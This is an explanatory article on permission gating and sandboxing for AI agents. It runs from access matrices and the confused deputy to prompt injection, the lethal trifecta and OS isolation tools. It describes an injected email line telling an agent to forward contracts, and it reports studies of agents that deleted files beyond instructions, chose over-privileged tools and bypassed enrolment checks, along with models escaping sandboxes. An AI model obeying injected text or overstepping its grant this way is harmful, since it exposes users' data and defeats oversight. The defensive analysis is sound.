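# Permission and capability gating for AI agents: limiting access to tools, sensors and data

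## What a permission gate is and why AI agents strain it

A permission gate is a check, outside a program, that determines what the program may read and change. When a text editor tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the person running the editor has the right to open it, and refuses if not. Nothing in the editor's code can change that decision, so the gate works whether the editor is well written, buggy or malicious. Computer scientists worked out most of the theory in the 1960s and 1970s, for machines that many people shared.

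AI agents are a newer kind of program to put behind such a gate. An agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses and calls tools (searching a mailbox, writing a file, submitting a form) to reach a goal someone has set. For example, a hypothetical expense assistant runs on an employee's laptop, gathers October's receipts from her mail and from one folder, fills in a spreadsheet and submits a single claim of at most £500. It needs some access to her mailbox and laptop to do that, but the mailbox also holds her salary letters and the laptop also holds client contracts, which are unrelated to the receipts.

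### The access matrix

The usual way to write down who may do what comes from Butler Lampson's *Protection* (1971), which describes a system by its objects, its domains and an access matrix. Objects are the things to be protected, such as files, processes and terminals. Domains are the parties that have access to them. Most later writers call these parties "subjects", and a subject can be a person or a running program. The access matrix $A$ has a row for each subject and a column for each object. The cell $A_{s,o}$ holds the rights that subject $s$ has over object $o$, and the system allows a request by $s$ to do $r$ to $o$ exactly when $r \in A_{s,o}$.

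A few cells for the expense assistant might look like this, with a dash for no access:

| | Receipts folder | Spreadsheet | Contracts folder | Claims system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | read, write | read, write | read, write | submit |
| Expense assistant | read | read, write | – | submit |
| Finance clerk | – | read | – | read, approve |

A cell that grants "submit" cannot limit the permission to one claim or to £500. Lampson's more general scheme lets the owner of an object supply a procedure that decides each request and keeps its own records. That procedure could count claims or enforce a spending ceiling.

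All of this depends on knowing who is asking. Lampson illustrated the point with an idealised system that adds the sender's number to the start of every message. If process 6389 sends 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, and the sender cannot change the first number.

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so designers do not store it as a table. They cut it up by column or by row. Cutting by column gives access-control lists: each object carries a list of the subjects that may use it and how. Cutting by row gives capabilities. Each subject holds a list of tokens, and each token names a resource and carries the right to use it. The subject cannot forge one. ("Capability" in this sense has nothing to do with what an AI model is able to do.)

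*Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's 1984 history of capability machines, traces the word "capability" to 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn at MIT designed a hypothetical operating system around the idea. Each process in their design has a capability list and refers to an entry by its position in the list. A process can create a subordinate process, which starts with an empty list, and the creator can give it only capabilities that the creator holds. For example, a user who was debugging could run an untested procedure where its errors could not destroy her other files.

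In principle, access-control lists (the columns of an access matrix) and capabilities (its rows) hold the same information, but programs request access differently under each. With access-control lists, a program gives a file's name, and the system looks up whether that program may have it. With capabilities, the program presents a token that both identifies the file and determines whether access is allowed.

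### What makes a gate trustworthy

A matrix is no use if programs can bypass it. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them would write programs to attack it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, file or device against a list of authorised references. The mechanism must be tamper-proof and run on every access. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

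Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not always run. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

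By this standard, a line in an agent's prompt telling it to leave the contracts alone is a request to the model, not a gate. The model has to apply the rule to itself, and nobody can test a large language model completely.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles drawn from experience. Complete mediation, which matches Anderson's demand that the check always run, requires every access to every object to be checked for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the results of earlier checks, because those results become outdated when someone's rights change. Least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of rights the job requires, which limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. Under fail-safe defaults, access is off until a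 rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to catch, because someone soon complains when an administrator forgets to grant a right, while probably nobody notices when she forgets to forbid one.

The other principles are quicker to state:

- Separation of privilege requires two keys in different hands, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that deceiving one holder is not enough.
- Economy of mechanism means keeping the gate small and simple, for much the same reason Anderson gave.
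- Least common mechanism warns that anything several users share, even a single variable, is a possible path for information between them.
- Open design means that the gate must still hold when attackers know how it works.
- Psychological acceptability concerns the people who set the rules. If they must translate what they want into a radically different language, they will make errors.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and practitioners have adopted them unevenly. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not caught on. The neglect of complete mediation is a particular problem for agents. A conventional program follows the paths its programmers wrote, so an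 unguarded path outside those could stay harmless for years, but an agent looking for a way to finish its task may well try it.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

A gate can apply its rules correctly and still allow something nobody meant to authorise. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" of this happening about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

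Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Staff had also modified the compiler to record statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL, and a user later learned that file's name.

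1. The user ran the compiler and gave (SYSX)BILL as the name of the debugging file.
2. The compiler passed that name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checked the requester. The compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the file was in SYSX, so the file opened.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

The operating system never compared the request with the user's own rights. The user supplied the name and the compiler supplied the right, but the request didn't record that they came from different sources. Hardy calls a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that another party induces it to misuse its own rights.

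Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but sending output to another directory is useful. It could refuse names in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state, for each request, whether it was using its own authority or its invoker's. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some authorities did not concern files. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

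With capabilities, staff install the compiler with one token, for the statistics file, and no general right over the directory. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a token for a file of her own. The compiler writes statistics with the staff's token and debugging output with hers. She can't use it to destroy the billing records because she has no token for them to pass. Typing the file's name doesn't help, since the compiler no longer opens files by name.

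Dennis and Van Horn's design already allowed this arrangement. *Early Capability Architectures* explains that a protected procedure in their design runs with its creator's capabilities plus one that the caller passes in, and that neither side can access anything else belonging to the other.

Hardy's story shows the flaw in ambient authority, the general name for rights that a program has without presenting anything for the specific request. Tymshare's compiler had such rights through a mark on its file. Programs on Unix and Windows ordinarily have them because of the account they run under, although hybrids exist, such as Capsicum, which adds capabilities to Unix. Hardy concluded more broadly that capabilities must be the foundation of a system, and that systems which added them to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. His story does not establish that much, and he had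 a stake in the conclusion as senior architect at a company whose product, KeyKOS, was a capability system.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in ordinary software that sends it a block of text, called the context, containing the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. If the model's reply includes a tool call, a structured request such as "search mail for 'receipt'", the software runs the matching code, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model answers without a tool call or the software stops the loop.

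The expense assistant might search the mailbox, open a message from a hotel, fetch the receipt it links to, and write £140 into the spreadsheet. The model generated the step of fetching the receipt after the message entered its context, and no programmer had written that step beforehand.

The model never accesses a file or a network connection directly. The software carries out each call and adds the result to the context, so the natural places for a gate are before each of those two steps. These gates are not enough for a tool that runs arbitrary commands, because the software can check only the one call, and the command may then open a hundred files. Gates in the operating system have to control access to those files.

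### Why agents strain the machinery

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, contrasts agents with conventional distributed systems, in which code fixes which component calls which and control logic is separate from untrusted data. An agent instead works out its next step at run time, from text that mixes instructions and observations.

Least privilege is hard to apply to an AI agent because the agent chooses its steps at run time. An administrator can read a compiler's code and list the files it needs, but the expense assistant's needs depend on what it finds, and different routes to the same goal can require different rights. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant preparing a report, which can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. The report may be the same either way, but using the hosted service discloses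 the records to another party. Tight permissions block useful discovery, while loose ones leave room for overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user asked for, whether or not an attacker is involved. An agent can also finish a task correctly after exceeding its bounds, so checking the result isn't enough to show that it stayed within them.

Mixing instructions with data opens the agent to prompt injection, in which material the agent reads contains text that the model treats as an instruction. Suppose the hotel's message contains, in small grey type, a sentence asking the reader to forward all recent contracts to a certain address. The employee's mail program would only display that sentence, but the assistant's model receives it in the same context as the employee's own request and may act on it. An attacker at Tymshare had one opening, the name of the debugging file, whereas every message,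 web page and document an agent reads is an opening. Zhou and Zhang describe the design problem as letting such material inform the agent's decisions without giving it authority merely because it is in the context.

How much harm follows depends on the agent's ambient authority. An agent that an employee starts from her own account can open everything she can, unless she arranges otherwise. If the assistant looks for contracts, the operating system finds that the request comes from a process running as the employee, who may read contracts. That identification is accurate, like the stamp on Lampson's messages, but it doesn't show that the hotel message prompted the request.

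Any one of these would be manageable alone. An injected instruction can do little harm through an agent with almost no rights, and broad rights are tolerable in a program whose behaviour people can work out by reading its code.

Capabilities would help the assistant less than they would have helped Tymshare. If it starts with tokens for only the receipts folder, the spreadsheet and one claim, no injected text can make it open the contracts. But capabilities don't affect which text the model follows, so the hotel message could still lead it to add an extra £90 taxi fare to the claim, using only the access it already has. Two tokens could separate the compiler's two jobs because each job used a different file, whereas the employee's wishes and a stranger's both concern the same claim.

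### Gating what the agent reads and what it does

A gate on perception controls what enters the model's context, such as which messages the mail search returns. A gate on action controls what the agent's tool calls send or change, such as an email to a supplier, a new row in the spreadsheet or a claim. Reads need guarding as well as actions, even though they may seem harmless because they change nothing.

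The early literature treated unauthorised reading as a harm in itself. Lampson listed reading or copying someone's data without permission alongside destroying it, and Saltzer and Schroeder listed unauthorised release of information with unauthorised modification and denial of use. A bad edit to a spreadsheet can usually be reversed from a backup, but a contract can't be taken back once a competitor has seen it. Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed controlling information after its release. For example, someone may give income figures to a tax adviser who must not pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. In 1975 they found that few computer systems could enforce such restrictions, and that the mechanisms for doing so were incomplete.

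Letting an agent read data creates further risks. Text in the context can turn up in any later tool call, so a clause from a contract might end up in the "notes" field of an expense claim, where a gate that checks only the amount and the recipient would miss it. If the model runs on another company's servers, the text leaves the laptop as soon as the software sends the context, before the agent takes any action. Injected instructions also reach the model through the text it reads. A mail search that returns only messages from known hotels and airlines keeps most strangers' text away from the model, but not text from someone who has broken into a hotel's account.

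Some tools both read data and send it out. Fetching a web page counts as a read, but the address in the request can contain data. An agent that requests a page whose address includes a client's name discloses that name. When the expense assistant follows the hotel's link, the system needs to check the address before sending the request and the page before passing it to the model.

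## Deciding what the agent needs to read and do

Someone has to decide what a gate should let through before anyone can build it. Zhou and Zhang separate an agent's authority, which is everything it could read or change with the permissions it holds, from its grant, the part of the user's authority that she hands over for one task. The expense assistant running under the employee's own account has all her authority but no grant, and her valid login doesn't supply one. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, notes that a valid credential might allow access to a system without establishing which actions there are authorised.

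Writing the grant starts with an inventory:

1. List every source the agent can read, including web pages and the output of its tools.
2. List every effect it can cause, such as editing a file, deleting a message or submitting a form.
3. List every channel through which data could leave. Some are easy to miss: Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, includes loading an image and showing the user a link to click.
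4. Strike out whatever the task does not use.

### The expense assistant's permission table

Suppose the employee's account gives access to 200,000 files and 40,000 messages. October's claim needs 30 files, 25 messages and one submission, so the agent needs to read about one file in 6,700 and one message in 1,600.

| | What the account reaches | What the task needs | Limit for the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
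| Files | read, change and delete 200,000 | read 30, change one | receipts folder: read only; spreadsheet: read and write |
| Mail | read and delete 40,000 messages, send new ones | read 25 | October messages from known hotels and airlines; no sending or deleting |
| Web | any address | receipts linked from those messages | exact links, on listed sites only |
| Claims system | any number of claims, any amount | submit one | her own October claim, at most £500 |
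| Command line | any program she can run | nothing | remove the tool |
| Camera, microphone, screen | whatever the account can use | nothing | off |

The last column matters because a list of permitted tools is too coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out five levels at which to apply least privilege: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the agent may pass (the £500 ceiling is a limit of this kind), how much of the output returns to the model, and what a sub-agent may inherit.

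Removing tools is still the simplest way to limit an agent. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give the example of an agent that summarises an email and has no use for tools that send, forward or delete mail. If those tools are available while it reads an attacker's message, the only defence left is the model's willingness to refuse. They grade tools by whether an effect is reversible, whether outsiders can see it and whether it transfers anything of value, and when in doubt they choose the higher grade. On that scale, editing the spreadsheet is a medium risk and submitting the claim is a high one. Reading is rated low risk, which is too low for an agent with access to client contracts. Removing tools also doesn't prevent bad arguments to the tools that remain, so it would not stop the agent from adding a £90 taxi fare to the claim because of the hotel's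 message.

Companies often skip this exercise. According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, they typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials when they configure it, covering every tool its role might need. Third-party additions can also give an agent more authority than it needs. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code, and identified 6,590 of them, just under a tenth, as over-privileged.

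### Three threats that call for different gates

Cutting unused permissions reduces the harm from any cause. The permissions left in the table can still lead to harm through an agent's mistakes or overreach, injected instructions, or a deceptive tool. A gate that works against one of these may not work against another.

An agent can misuse its access through a mistake or overreach, without any attacker involved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of them, someone suffered confirmed harm; the others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, and reviewed its work.

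They found the model at fault in 168 reports, some of which fit several categories. In 76, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for instance deleting files when the user had asked it to archive them. In 50, it pursued the right goal but went too far, as when an agent told to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code. In 27, it used a tool clumsily. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, which that character stands for on the command line. Written instructions were a poor safeguard. Agents ignored them in 38 reports, and in 28 the instructions had dropped out of the context when the software condensed a long session.

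The software around the model contributed to 218 reports. In 77 of them, the product enforced rules on its own file tools but not on the command line, so an agent blocked from opening a file with the reading tool could still print it with a shell command. In 52, filters on the text of commands failed because blocking the usual delete command leaves many other ways to delete. This is why the expense assistant's table lists effects and removes the command line.

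The same study also provides evidence against fixing every permission in advance. Rigid policies contributed to 130 reports. Permissive ones allowed the damage, while restrictive ones blocked legitimate work until users switched them off. One user disabled delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A permission table written beforehand can work for a predictable task such as a monthly expense claim, but a coding agent's table has to change with each task because its needs do.

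Injected instructions appear in only 21 of the 290 reports, but this is weak evidence that they are rare. People notice and report a wiped drive, while a stolen password may leave no trace. Public reports also can't be used to count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Backups would help many victims of an agent's mistakes, but they do little against theft. The useful gates against injection control whose text reaches the model and where data can go afterwards.

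A dishonest tool behaves differently from its description. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. The expense assistant, for example, might use a currency converter that secretly keeps a copy of everything it receives. The agent's call would look like an ordinary conversion to a gate that inspects it. The tool's own access to files and network connections therefore has to be limited, and the agent should send it only an amount and a currency from the receipt.

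### Dangerous combinations

Permissions that look harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch private data and send it to the attacker. An agent that reads email is exposed to untrusted content because anyone can write to the address. A single tool can supply all three parts. For example, GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents discover and call tools, could read public issues filed by an attacker, read private code repositories, and publish changes.

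The test does not measure how likely the model is to obey an attacker. Willison thinks it shouldn't, because nobody can reliably stop models from following an attacker's instructions, and a filter that catches 95% of attacks fails by the standards of web security. He advises users who mix tools from different suppliers to avoid the combination entirely.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this and loosens it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

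- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three may still run, but only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Approval becomes less effective once people tire of prompts and approve without reading. The agent may also change configuration partway through. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its outward channels before opening internal systems.

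The expense assistant has all three properties even after the cuts in its table. It reads strangers' messages [A], sees private mail [B] and submits a claim [C]. Accepting only known senders weakens [A] without removing it, and dropping [B] would leave the assistant without receipts. The practical choice is to restrict [C]. The assistant prepares the claim, the employee checks and submits it, and the web tool fetches only exact links on listed sites. Meta sets similar limits on a hypothetical travel assistant, which must get confirmation for every booking and cannot visit addresses it has constructed.

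Willison's test concerns data theft, so it misses the £90 taxi fare, which involves no leaked data. Meta's rule covers the fare because its property [C] includes changes of state. But neither test measures the extent of each property. Both count an agent that can read 25 messages and one that can read 40,000 as having private access, although a successful attack on the second would be far worse. Neither test deals with honest mistakes, and Meta offers its rule as a supplement to least privilege. A tool that does more than its description says can also send data out without anyone having listed it as an outward channel.

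Checking agents one at a time can also miss risks that arise when their permissions combine, a problem that *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines within companies. For example, one agent might read private mail and write summaries to a shared folder, while another reads the folder and can send messages outside. Each could pass the test alone, so the inventory has to cover the whole group.

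### Choosing the plan before the permissions

The table takes the assistant's plan as given, but a plan that uses more access than the task needs can make excessive permissions look necessary. In Zhou and Zhang's report-writing example, the plan that uses a hosted service also retrieves a broader dataset than the local plan, yet it may need every permission it includes. An administrator who saw only that plan could remove every permission it doesn't need and still grant more than the report requires.

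They write the better procedure as a condition. Let $\Pi_q(g)$ be the plans that achieve goal $g$ to at least quality $q$, let $A(\pi)$ be the permissions that plan $\pi$ requires, and let $G$ be the permissions already in the grant. The agent should look for

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G.$$

If several plans qualify, the choice depends on how much access and disclosure each involves, what it costs and how much work it creates for the user. If no plan qualifies, the system can request a specific addition to $G$, offer a reduced result or ask what the user wants. For the expense assistant, reading receipts on the laptop satisfies the condition. Uploading them to an online scanning service does not, because $G$ doesn't include permission to send them there.

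Since an agent may have to look around before it can plan, Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first and treating any later expansion as a separate request. Text from third parties should also be unable to widen the grant. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on the agent's authority from a prediction of what the task needs, before any repository text or tool output is available, so instructions injected through either cannot influence the ceiling.

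Once there is a plan, software can search for permissions that cover it. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this for OAuth, the standard that lets a user allow an application to act on her account at another service without giving it her password. OAuth groups permissions into named scopes, each covering certain operations. MiniScope ranks one scope as broader than another, and so more sensitive, if it supports more tools. It then selects scopes by solving an integer program in which every call in the plan needs a scope that covers it, and the solver searches for the least-privileged selection. The user approves any new permissions, and the software checks each later call against them.

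Zhu and colleagues tested this on invented requests across ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. When language models chose the permissions themselves, proprietary models reached only 70–83% optimality and open-source models 20–34%. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models both omitted permissions the work required and granted unused or sensitive ones.

MiniScope can restrict access only as finely as the available scopes allow. If the mail service has a single scope for reading mail, the smallest grant still gives the agent access to all 40,000 messages, and an injected instruction can make it read more of them than the task requires. The method also assumes that tools behave as specified, so it offers little protection against a malicious tool, though it does keep a faulty service from compromising the others. Because it starts from the agent's plan,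 it can't detect when another plan would need less access.

A task may have no single smallest grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, compared grants by the operations they allow, using the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. One grant counts as smaller than another only if its operations are a proper subset of the other's. For 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, two or more sufficient grants were minimal and none contained another, compared with 3.2% of Google's resource tasks. To read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent can hold a scope covering 286 operations, some of which write data, or a read-only scope covering 565 operations across more services. Someone worried about damage would choose the read-only scope, while someone worried about disclosure might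 choose the one with fewer operations. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't show how often deployed agents meet this problem, but they support Xu's proposal to show the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

### Agents that choose the stronger tool

If a grant includes both a narrow tool and a broad one, the agent decides which to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested that choice with eleven models in 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task alone. The first call to a lower-privilege tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a repeat call worked. The higher-privilege tools worked immediately. Agents had at most five turns, and the researchers counted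 a failure whenever an agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, reached 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but did so after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. Some of those late switches are understandable, since a person might also change approach after two failures. It is harder to excuse Qwen3-4B, which got a single "please retry" error when asked to enrol a student and then forced the entry through with an administrative tool that bypassed the checks.

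Yang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Prompting.** They told agents to prefer minimal privileges and to retry at the same level before escalating. This lowered the rates, but the effect weakened once tools had failed.
- **General safety training.** Training against harmful requests cut Ministral-8B's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, yet its over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B they rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.
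- **Training on privilege itself.** The researchers showed models worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward finishing with lower-privilege tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general tests.

The last result may overstate how well the method works. The training tasks were new but had the same design as the test, including lower-privilege tools that fail once and then work, and a model could learn to expect that pattern. Even after this training, Qwen3-8B chose too much privilege in more than a quarter of tasks, so an administrator who knows that the narrow tool is enough should not grant the broad one.

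## Restricting files, programs and network access in the operating system

The expense assistant's table allows it to use one folder of receipts and one spreadsheet. The operating system's kernel is the natural place to block access to the rest of the laptop's 200,000 files, because it controls the disk, the memory and the network card, and ordinary programs can use them only through requests to it. Whether an agent tried to read a contract with its own file tool, a Python script or a shell command, the attempt would end in the same request to the kernel.

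### From the program to the kernel's decision

Programmers call such a request a system call. Suppose the expense assistant has started a script on a Linux laptop, and the script tries to read a client contract:

1. The script calls `open` with the file's path. Library code puts the number of the system call and its arguments into the processor's registers and executes a special instruction.
2. The processor switches to a privileged mode and jumps to a fixed entry point in the kernel. The script cannot pick another entry point or rewrite the kernel, because the processor protects that memory.
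3. If the process has a seccomp filter (explained below), the kernel runs the filter on the call's number and arguments.
4. The kernel follows the path one directory at a time, checking whether the process's account may pass through each. It then compares the account with the file's owner, group and permission bits.
5. Any security modules in the kernel apply their own rules. They can refuse a request that passed step 4, but they can't rescue one that failed it.
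6. If every check passes, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. The script uses that number to read the contents.

Ordinary account checks alone would let the script read the contract, because it runs with the employee's ambient authority. The operating system also checks the permission bits only when the script opens the file. If the employee later removes read permission, a script that already holds the file descriptor can keep reading. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted reusing earlier access decisions in this way.

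Network connections work similarly, but the kernel has less information for deciding whether to allow them. The program first looks up a name such as claims.example.com and receives a numeric address. It then asks the kernel for a socket, the network counterpart of an open file, and calls `connect` with the address and a port number. The kernel receives the address but not the name, and many unrelated websites can share one address. Addresses also have no owner or permission bits, so an ordinary Linux account can connect anywhere unless a firewall or another restriction forbids it. A kernel can therefore easily block all network access, but it can't reliably limit a program to particular sites.

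### Rules that a program cannot relax

The file's owner sets the permission bits in step 4, an arrangement known as discretionary access control. Any program running as the employee can change them too, so if the agent finds that a file is read-only, it can make it writable with one command.

Under mandatory access control, an administrator writes the rules and the kernel applies them even to a file's owner. Two Linux security modules do this differently. SELinux labels every process and file, and its rules set what a process with one label may do to a file with another. AppArmor gives each program a list of the paths it may use. Either could keep the agent's process out of the contracts folder while letting the employee's word processor open it under the same account. Both require trust in the kernel, whoever wrote the rules and everyone with administrator rights, since an administrator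 can load different rules. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, use the same scheme but label agents and tools instead of processes and files.

System-wide rules are awkward for a tool that a developer installs on her own. Seccomp, Landlock, Seatbelt and Capsicum let a program give up rights before it runs something it doesn't trust. The restrictions pass to every process it starts afterwards, and none of those processes can remove them. The software around the model can restrict the process that runs a shell command and keep its own rights.

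On Linux, seccomp filters system calls by their number and the values in the registers. For `open`, the register holds only the memory address of the file's path, and the filter can't read the path itself. Seccomp can therefore block a process from creating network sockets, but it can't allow the process to open one file and not another. It is mainly useful for blocking rarely used system calls, since each one exposes more kernel code to attack by a hostile program.

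Landlock, also on Linux, can restrict access to particular files. A program can use it to limit its own file access to reading under one directory and writing under another. Recent kernels can also restrict outgoing TCP connections, which most web traffic uses, but only by port number and not by destination. Landlock doesn't check some operations, so a confined program may still learn that a forbidden file exists and how large it is.

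Namespaces instead change what a process can name. A process in its own mount namespace has its own directory tree, and one in a fresh network namespace has no connection to the outside. Bubblewrap, a small Linux program, uses both to build a restricted view and start a command inside it. If that view contains the receipts folder but no contracts folder, the command can't open the contracts because their path doesn't exist there. If whoever builds the view includes the home directory for convenience, the command can reach the contracts again. Ordinary users also need another feature, user namespaces, to build such views, and this exposes more kernel code to them. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Ubuntu has blocked Bubblewrap from using user namespaces by default since version 24.04, so an administrator must add an exemption.

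On macOS, Seatbelt takes a profile that lists permitted operations, and the kernel checks the process's operations against it. A profile can cover file access, network connections, starting programs and sending messages to other applications. This range is convenient, but a profile that allows messages to a powerful application in effect allows anything that application will do on request.

Capsicum, on FreeBSD, comes closest to the capability systems of the 1960s. Once a program enters capability mode, the kernel refuses any call that refers to something by a system-wide name, such as a full path or a network address. The program can use only the descriptors it already holds or receives from another process, and each descriptor can be restricted, for example to reading but not writing. A descriptor for a folder lets the program open any file beneath it. The program that hands out the descriptors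 has to choose them well. Most existing software opens files by path and stops working in capability mode. This is a serious drawback for coding agents, which spend much of their time running other people's programs.

### Containers, virtual machines and the shared kernel

A container packages several of these mechanisms. Docker, the best-known container system, starts a program in its own namespaces with a seccomp filter, limits on memory and processor time, and a prepared set of files. The agent sees those files and any folders the user shares. Zhong and colleagues point out that Docker and Bubblewrap both fix the set of visible files at launch, so adding a folder normally means building a new container, and that a process under Landlock can tighten its restrictions but never loosen them. These limits help against an attacker but are inconvenient when an agent's needs change partway through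 a task.

All the containers on a machine use the same kernel. Linux offers programs several hundred system calls, which run code for filesystems, network protocols and device drivers. A flaw in any kernel code that a confined process can reach may give that process the kernel's own rights, and then none of the checks above apply. Anderson thought 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify, and Linux's source code runs to tens of millions of lines, although no single machine loads all of it.

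A virtual machine gives the agent's programs their own kernel, which handles their system calls. An attacker who exploits a flaw in this guest kernel gains control of only the virtual machine. To reach the laptop, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the hypervisor (the software that keeps virtual machines apart, with help from the processor) or in the simulated devices it provides. Small virtual machines, often called micro-VMs, leave out most of those devices and start from a minimal set of files, so they start faster and have less to attack. They still use more memory than a container.

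A virtual machine's stronger isolation doesn't protect against misuse of access that the user grants on purpose. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak what the agent can read, and that an agent can still damage a project folder mounted as writable. Isolation also doesn't change what data goes to the model's provider. A virtual machine is worth using mainly when an agent runs code from strangers, as a coding agent does each time it installs a package. The expense assistant has no command line, so an attacker would have to get past the few programs that handle its mail and receipts before attacking the kernel.

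### Windows execution containers

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer uses one configuration file to list the files and network destinations an agent needs, and MXC turns the list into rules for the isolation mechanism the developer selects. Microsoft announced general availability on 7 October in *Microsoft Execution Containers*, which gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the production server's configuration, but it can't edit that configuration, even if doing so looks like the quickest way to finish. The agent doesn't control the MXC policy, so code it generates can't add permissions.

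The French technology site Clubic, in Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, lists four types of container:

| Container | What it separates | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Process | one program's files and network access from the rest of the user's session | code that a model has just written |
| Session | account, desktop and clipboard | long tasks and graphical applications |
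| Linux, through Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) | a Linux environment on the Windows machine | Linux development tools |
| Micro-VM (experimental) | the whole workload, behind a hypervisor | the riskiest operations |

According to ilSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, a process container on Windows uses AppContainer, an existing Windows mechanism, while MXC uses Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. A process container starts quickly but leaves the agent in the user's own session. A session container runs under a separate account, so Windows can record which actions were the agent's, and the agent can't send clicks to the user's windows. Microsoft presents micro-VMs partly as a response to research finding that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

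There is little independent evidence yet on how well MXC enforces its restrictions. In notes accompanying the June preview, Microsoft told developers not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary, because some of the generated policies were known to be too permissive. On Windows, that preview could not yet block named paths or filter network hosts. The warning did not apply to the October release, but a company adopting that release should test those two functions first. Central management was also incomplete at the release. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that policies for Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, would follow "soon".

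### How coding agents combine files and network

Claude Code's sandbox restricts the shell commands that the agent runs and any processes they start, using Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Even inside the project, the sandbox blocks writes to Claude Code's settings and to scripts that run automatically, because a command that could edit those might give later commands more access.

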